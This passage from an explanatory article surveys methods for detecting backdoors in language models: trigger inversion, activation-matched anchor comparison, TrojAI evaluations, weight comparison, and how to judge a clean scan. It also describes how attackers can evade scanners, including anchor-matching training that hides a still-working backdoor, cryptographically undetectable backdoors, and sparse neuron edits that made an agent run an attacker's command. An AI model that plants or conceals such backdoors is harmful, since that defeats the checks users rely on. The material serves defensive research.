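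The researchers tested three small backdoors, each with a fixed response, in versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The backdoors produced their responses on 91% to 96% of the prompts that contained their triggers and on at most 1% of the others.

In the simplest model, any mention of fruit made the model refuse to answer. The quick version ranked features for fruit and harvests first, even when the researchers gave it only the words "I won't answer". The second backdoor was triggered only when fruit and snow sports were both mentioned, and the optimised version ranked features for both among its top three.

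In the third test, which was blind, one researcher built the backdoor and another had to find the trigger, knowing only that it made the model say "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The eight top features were only a hint, since they included astrological signs and divine guidance but also medical conditions, emails and the word "usher". The second researcher tested prompts that combined these ideas in different ways and correctly concluded that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

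These backdoors were easier to find because each response was related to its trigger. For example, someone who reads a complaint about pseudoscience might guess that the trigger is astrology without searching for it.

The method failed in more realistic cases. The researchers trained a model on documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to work back from a warning about bananas to peanuts. They found features for food safety, gluten and thunderstorms, but none for peanuts. They also asked an ordinary Llama model to name two moons and looked for what would make it answer "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars. The quick version of the method placed a feature for Martian minerals in the top ten at only one of the three layers they examined. It ranked eighth, below features for punishment and biblical characters.

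The optimised vectors made the model talk about the peanut danger or name the moons of Mars, but the vectors' features did not explain why. Searches for trigger strings often run into the same problem. Qin and colleagues suggest that realistic mechanisms may be too complicated for this approach, or that their methods may not be robust enough. They have stopped this work but still think it is worth pursuing.

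### Comparing the model with a copy trained to imitate it

A third approach requires no guess about either the trigger or the behaviour. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a clean public model, called the anchor, and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The two models should then differ most on inputs related to the trigger. For a prompt $x$, the difference is

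$$s(x)=\sum_{l}\Big(1-\cos\big(h_l^{\text{anchor}}(x),\,h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big),$$

where $h_l(x)$ is the list of activations at layer $l$ for the last token of the prompt.

Their main example is a model that quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on a different subject. The Harry Potter group ranked first, about six standard deviations above the average, even though its prompts did not express obsession and so did not activate the backdoor. A group about being obsessed with some other fictional series scored 2.7 standard deviations above the average. This second result is weaker evidence, because one or two groups would score that high by chance if the scores followed a bell curve.

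The method ranks subjects, and a person has to interpret the ranking. In another model, the backdoor activated only when a user both claimed to work for the US government and asked about policy. Groups about education policy and groups about claiming to be a civil rights lawyer ranked high separately, so someone would still have to think of combining them.

It also requires prompts that come close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues had a language model write the groups without telling it about any backdoor, but they also specified a few groups near the triggers on their own. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain prompts like these. That is plausible when the trigger is a topic like Harry Potter, but less so when it is a rare one.

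An arbitrary trigger string has no related subjects for a search to find. Two of the test models comply with harmful requests when the prompt ends in a memorised string. The highest-ranked groups for these models were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and similar crimes. This suggests that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but it doesn't identify the string.

The results also depend on the choice of anchor. For two backdoored Qwen models, replacing a Qwen anchor with a Llama one reduced the triggered prompts' score from 8–10 standard deviations to 3–4, and the highest-ranked groups were much less relevant. The main tests covered 12 models with known or suspected hidden behaviours and no clean ones. Some group always ranks first, even for a clean model, so these tests do not show how often a clean model would look suspicious.

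An attacker who expects this method can train the suspect model to stay close to the anchor. In the Harry Potter model, a moderate version of this training moved the relevant group from first place to 31st, and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. The strongest version moved the group to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. The moderate version could still serve an attacker, because a person who reads only the top ten groups would miss one in 31st place, and a backdoor that works about half the time can do harm. This weakens Haselhorst and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor.

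They also used the Harry Potter model to test the idea behind the Microsoft scanner, that a backdoored model will output memorised training examples when it generates text freely. Only one of 512 free samples related to the backdoor, and it was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not activate the backdoor. The trigger appeared far more often in Microsoft's own tests, but those models were trained on much more poisoned data than this one, for which the share was about 5%. Haselhorst and colleagues also did not run the full scanner.

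The two methods may work better together. Scoring the 512 samples by the difference between the suspect and the anchor put the question about the book second, between two strings of numbers. A person reading the first few samples would have seen the words "Harry Potter", but would still have had to discover that the backdoor responds only to obsession.

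## Judging a scanner and a clean result

A scanner either flags a model or reports it clean, and neither result means much unless the user knows how often the scanner is wrong. Researchers measure this by running the scanner on models they already know to be backdoored or clean. The detection rate is the share of backdoored models that the scanner flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. Lowering the threshold for a flag usually increases both rates.

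### What the scores measure

AUC is the chance that a scanner scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one. It doesn't depend on a threshold, but scanners with the same AUC can catch very different shares of backdoored models at a low false-alarm rate. Suppose one scanner scores 80% of the backdoored models above every clean model and ranks the rest at random among the clean ones. Its AUC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Another scores 10% of the clean models above every backdoored model and the other 90% below, so its AUC is also 0.9. The first can catch 80% of the backdoored models without a false alarm, while the second can't catch any without flagging at least 10% of the clean models.

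A scanner must be tested on many clean models to show that false alarms are rare. Microsoft's scanner for language models flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner with a false-positive rate of 5% would do that about half the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, we would need to test about 300 clean models and get no false alarms.

A stricter test counts a detection only if the scanner also names the right target. This is stronger evidence when there are many possible targets, because a random guess is right half the time with two labels but only 1% of the time with 100. Recovering the planted trigger is harder still. In the *CSO-LLM* experiments, PICCOLO found most of the backdoored review classifiers but recovered very little of the planted phrase. Such a scanner can help someone decide whether to reject a model, but not which phrase to block.

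### When backdoors are rare

Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The probability that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.9}{0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 0.018,$$

or about one flag in 57. If half the models had backdoors, as in most research tests, 95% of the same scanner's flags would be real. A second scanner would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, about one in four models flagged by both would have a backdoor. In practice the gain is likely to be smaller, because a natural trigger can mislead several scanners at once.

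A clean result from this scanner lowers the probability of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500. However, the 90% detection rate applies only to the kinds of backdoor in the test. If the attacker used a trigger form that the search doesn't cover, the scanner may flag the model only 5% of the time, the same rate at which it flags clean models. A clean result would then leave the probability at one in 1,000.

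### How TrojAI tested scanners

The TrojAI programme tested scanners on models that the research teams could not see. For each detection round, NIST usually released some models for training and kept back a test set and a holdout set. Teams submitted their scanners as self-contained programs, and NIST ran them on its own machines without a network connection, so they could not inspect the hidden models or adjust a scanner by hand. A team could submit roughly every 12 hours and might gradually learn about the test set from its scores, which the holdout set was meant to expose. Later rounds provided fewer training models, in some cases only one clean and one backdoored.

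The programme started with image classifiers in 2020 and later added other kinds of model:

| Domain | Datasets | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Text tasks, such as sentiment and question answering | 6 | 6,882 |
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 |
| Cybersecurity, such as malware detection | 6 | 2,568 |
| Reinforcement learning (agents in simulated worlds) | 4 | 1,912 |
| Object detection | 2 | 918 |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 |

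Language models therefore make up only 1% of the collection, and the largest has 9 billion parameters.

At first, the main score was cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Giving a clean model a 99.9% probability of having a backdoor incurs a penalty of 6.9, compared with 2.3 for a probability of 90%. Teams learned to avoid extreme answers. In the twelfth round, one team submitted a scanner that answered only 0 or 0.92. It had the best cross-entropy of the round, 0.147, and an AUC of 0.958. Another of the team's submissions had a worse cross-entropy, 0.244, but a higher AUC, 0.992, meaning it was better at telling clean models from backdoored ones. The programme later made AUC its main measure.

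### Trigger inversion and weight analysis

The main alternative to trigger inversion in TrojAI was weight analysis, which looks for statistical signs of a backdoor in the weights without running the model on any input. One version trains a simple classifier on the weights of models known to be clean or backdoored. The table shows the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list under trigger inversion, and the AUC of this weight classifier in its standard form. A dash means they give no figure in these comparisons.

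| Round | Trigger inversion | Weight classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, four rounds, 2020–21 | 0.91–0.93 | – |
| Text tasks, five rounds, 2021–22 | 0.92–0.95 | – |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Reinforcement learning, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement learning, August 2023 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
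| Question answering, August 2023 | – | 0.97 |
| Android malware detection, November 2023 | 0.99 | – |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.71 | – |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | – |

Weight analysis worked in the August 2022 object-detection round, where the models came from a single dataset and two network designs, so the labelled examples closely resembled the models under test. The February 2023 object-detection models used more varied datasets and designs, and the weight classifier did little better than guessing. Weight analysis also depends on how developers trained the models. Models fine-tuned from the same original have similar weights, which makes an attacker's change easier to see. Models trained from scratch differ widely even when they are all clean, and trigger inversion worked better on these.

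Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models with labelled examples to compare, while trigger inversion takes more computation but did better on larger models. Inversion can also return a trigger for a person to test, whereas weight analysis gives only a score. But some of the methods they count as inversion do not reconstruct a trigger. One, for reinforcement learning, measures how strongly an agent's choices depend on each part of its input. The two methods with perfect scores on language models were BAIT, which searches for the output that the trigger forces, and a test for unusually well-memorised text.

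The perfect scores on language models also came from a test set of only 12 models, whose triggers and responses were fixed pieces of text. If half of the models were clean, a scanner with a 39% false-positive rate would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of those six. The next language-model round, in October 2024, had 136 test models, and the submitted scanners had AUCs below 0.6. Reese and colleagues call language models an unsolved problem because there are so many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

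### Scanners that work only on familiar models

The TrojAI evaluators checked whether scanners had become too specialised by running those from the second, third and fourth image rounds on models from the other rounds. Several did well only on the round they were built for. The second-round scanners from a team including Purdue and Rutgers universities did well on that round but poorly on the fourth. Some of the team's fourth-round scanners did well on the second and fourth rounds and fairly well on the third, so exposure to more kinds of model seems to have helped.

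Some scanners also overfitted to their training models. In the fourth round, three of the same team's early submissions scored very well on the public models but poorly on both hidden sets. The teams the evaluators examined had similar scores on the test and holdout sets, which suggests that they had not tuned their scanners to the test set through repeated submissions.

Scanner accuracy also varied with how the scanned models had been trained. In the September 2022 image round, the better scanners correctly classified 87% of models with more than 15 classes but only 76% of those with fewer. In the object-detection round a month earlier, they correctly classified 95% of models trained without random changes to brightness and colour, compared with 79% of those trained with them. Other patterns reversed between rounds. For example, less accurate models were harder to classify in February 2021,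 but more accurate ones were harder in September 2022. These comparisons can't establish causes because many settings varied at once, and the February 2021 analysis covered only about 300 models when some 900 million combinations of settings were possible.

A scanner's accuracy also depends on its own settings. The evaluators took an object-detection scanner with an AUC of 0.987 and retrained it with 128 different values of its learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Across 119 models, 10% of its results were wrong, compared with 1.4% when they varied another setting instead. A published detection rate therefore applies only to the settings that were tested, and anyone who changes them needs to test the scanner again.

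### Backdoors that leave less to find

A trigger that works only some of the time can still do harm, and the attacker may need less poisoned data to plant it. The evaluators tested scanners on question-answering models whose backdoors were too unreliable for the original round, which required a score of at least 0.75 on a measure of how closely the model's answers matched the ones the attacker wanted. Most of these backdoors scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The median drop in the scanners' AUC was less than 0.05.

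Results were worse for language models. The evaluators ran the four best scanners from the April 2024 round, all with a perfect AUC, on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. Some scanners still did well, but the worst did no better than guessing. So a scanner with a perfect score on reliable backdoors may still miss unreliable ones.

A team at Indiana University Bloomington studied why some backdoors are harder to detect. They treat a backdoored model as having learned a slightly different distribution of inputs and answers from a clean one, and measure the distance $d$ between the two. In the ideal case, the distributions differ in substance only on inputs that carry the trigger. Let $a$ be the share of such inputs in the distribution that the backdoored model has learned, and let $b$ be their share in ordinary data. The distance is the extra probability that the first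 distribution gives to triggered inputs and their answers, so when $a$ is larger than $b$,

$$a - b \;\le\; d \;\le\; a.$$

Suppose $a$ is 5%. If the trigger is a rare string that appears in 0.1% of ordinary texts, the distance is between 0.049 and 0.05. If the trigger is a common word that appears in 4% of ordinary texts, the distance could be as low as 0.01, depending on how much the forced answers differ from the usual ones.

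The Indiana team identifies four factors: how many inputs the trigger works on, how rare triggered inputs normally are, how heavily training over-represents them, and how much the answers change. Imperfect backdoors can be easier to detect because variants of the trigger also work or because the model's answers change on some ordinary inputs. The distance measures how much there is to find but doesn't predict whether a particular search will find it. Gradient searches, for example, also depend on how sharply the model responds near the trigger, which an attacker can alter.

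### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that no efficient scanner can find every backdoor if standard assumptions in cryptography hold. "Efficient" excludes methods whose running time grows too fast to be practical, such as trying every possible input.

Their first result applies to any model and uses a digital signature scheme. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature, but nobody else can feasibly forge one. The backdoored model changes its answer only when the input contains a valid signature, so a scanner would have to forge one to find a working trigger by querying the model. The proof covers only scanners that send inputs and read outputs. Someone with the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

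The second result applies when the person checking the model has the architecture, the weights and the training data, but only for learning algorithms that draw a set of features at random and then learn how to combine them. The attacker uses the agreed data and algorithm but tampers with the random draws. No efficient test can then distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one. Goldwasser and colleagues do not prove this for the deep networks that most scanners examine.

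These proofs rule out a universal detector, so a clean result cannot guarantee that no attacker has planted a backdoor. They don't show that scanners fail against the simpler backdoors that most attacks use. Reese and colleagues cite the work as one reason TrojAI turned to repairing models, since a repair might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. A buyer could also try to control the training. The second attack needs tampered random draws, so a buyer could block it by supplying or checking them.

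### Other evidence for a clean result

A company can also compare a model's weights with those of a trusted original. Microsoft recommends this as a defence against an attack in which its researchers planted a backdoor in an AI agent by editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons, without retraining. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports that the agent passed standard safety tests, but a change of date could make it run an attacker's command. Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could spot unusual edits when asked to audit the weights. But reliable detection required the original, and one of the researchers said no scan could prove a model safe beyond doubt.

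The comparison is simplest when the supplier says the model is an exact copy, because any difference contradicts that claim. If the supplier has fine-tuned the model, many weights will differ for legitimate reasons. Microsoft advises looking for large changes concentrated in a few places, because ordinary fine-tuning changes weights more broadly. Concentrated changes fit an edit to a few neurons, but an attacker who plants a backdoor by fine-tuning may also change the weights broadly. The comparison cannot reveal a backdoor that is already in the original.

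Comparing weights and searching for triggers do not replace a malware scan, because a model file can also contain ordinary malicious code that runs as soon as someone loads it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this risk from a backdoor in the weights. For AI agents, Microsoft also recommends limiting permissions, running generated code in isolation and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. These measures limit the damage from a backdoor that every check has missed.

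### What a scan report should state

"No backdoor found" is too vague to act on, because it doesn't say what the search could have found. A useful report states the limits of the search in enough detail for someone else to repeat or extend it. For example, a report on a film-review classifier might include the following:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger forms searched | Fixed English phrases at the start or end of a review, but no styles, topics or input lengths |
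| Trigger lengths | One to three tokens |
| Outputs searched | Both labels, counting only triggers that flip at least 90% of reviews |
| Data | 50 clean reviews for the search and 200 others to test its results |
| Computing budget | 20 hours on one graphics card, with both searches completed |
| Measured error rates | 54 of 60 backdoored models found and 3 of 60 clean models flagged, all with the same settings |
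| Model identity | A digital fingerprint of the file, and whether anyone compared the weights with the original |

A reader of this report could see that the scan would probably miss a ten-word trigger, or one that works on half of reviews. The description of the computing budget should list any searches that stopped early, because otherwise a search that ran out of time can be mistaken for one that finished and found nothing.
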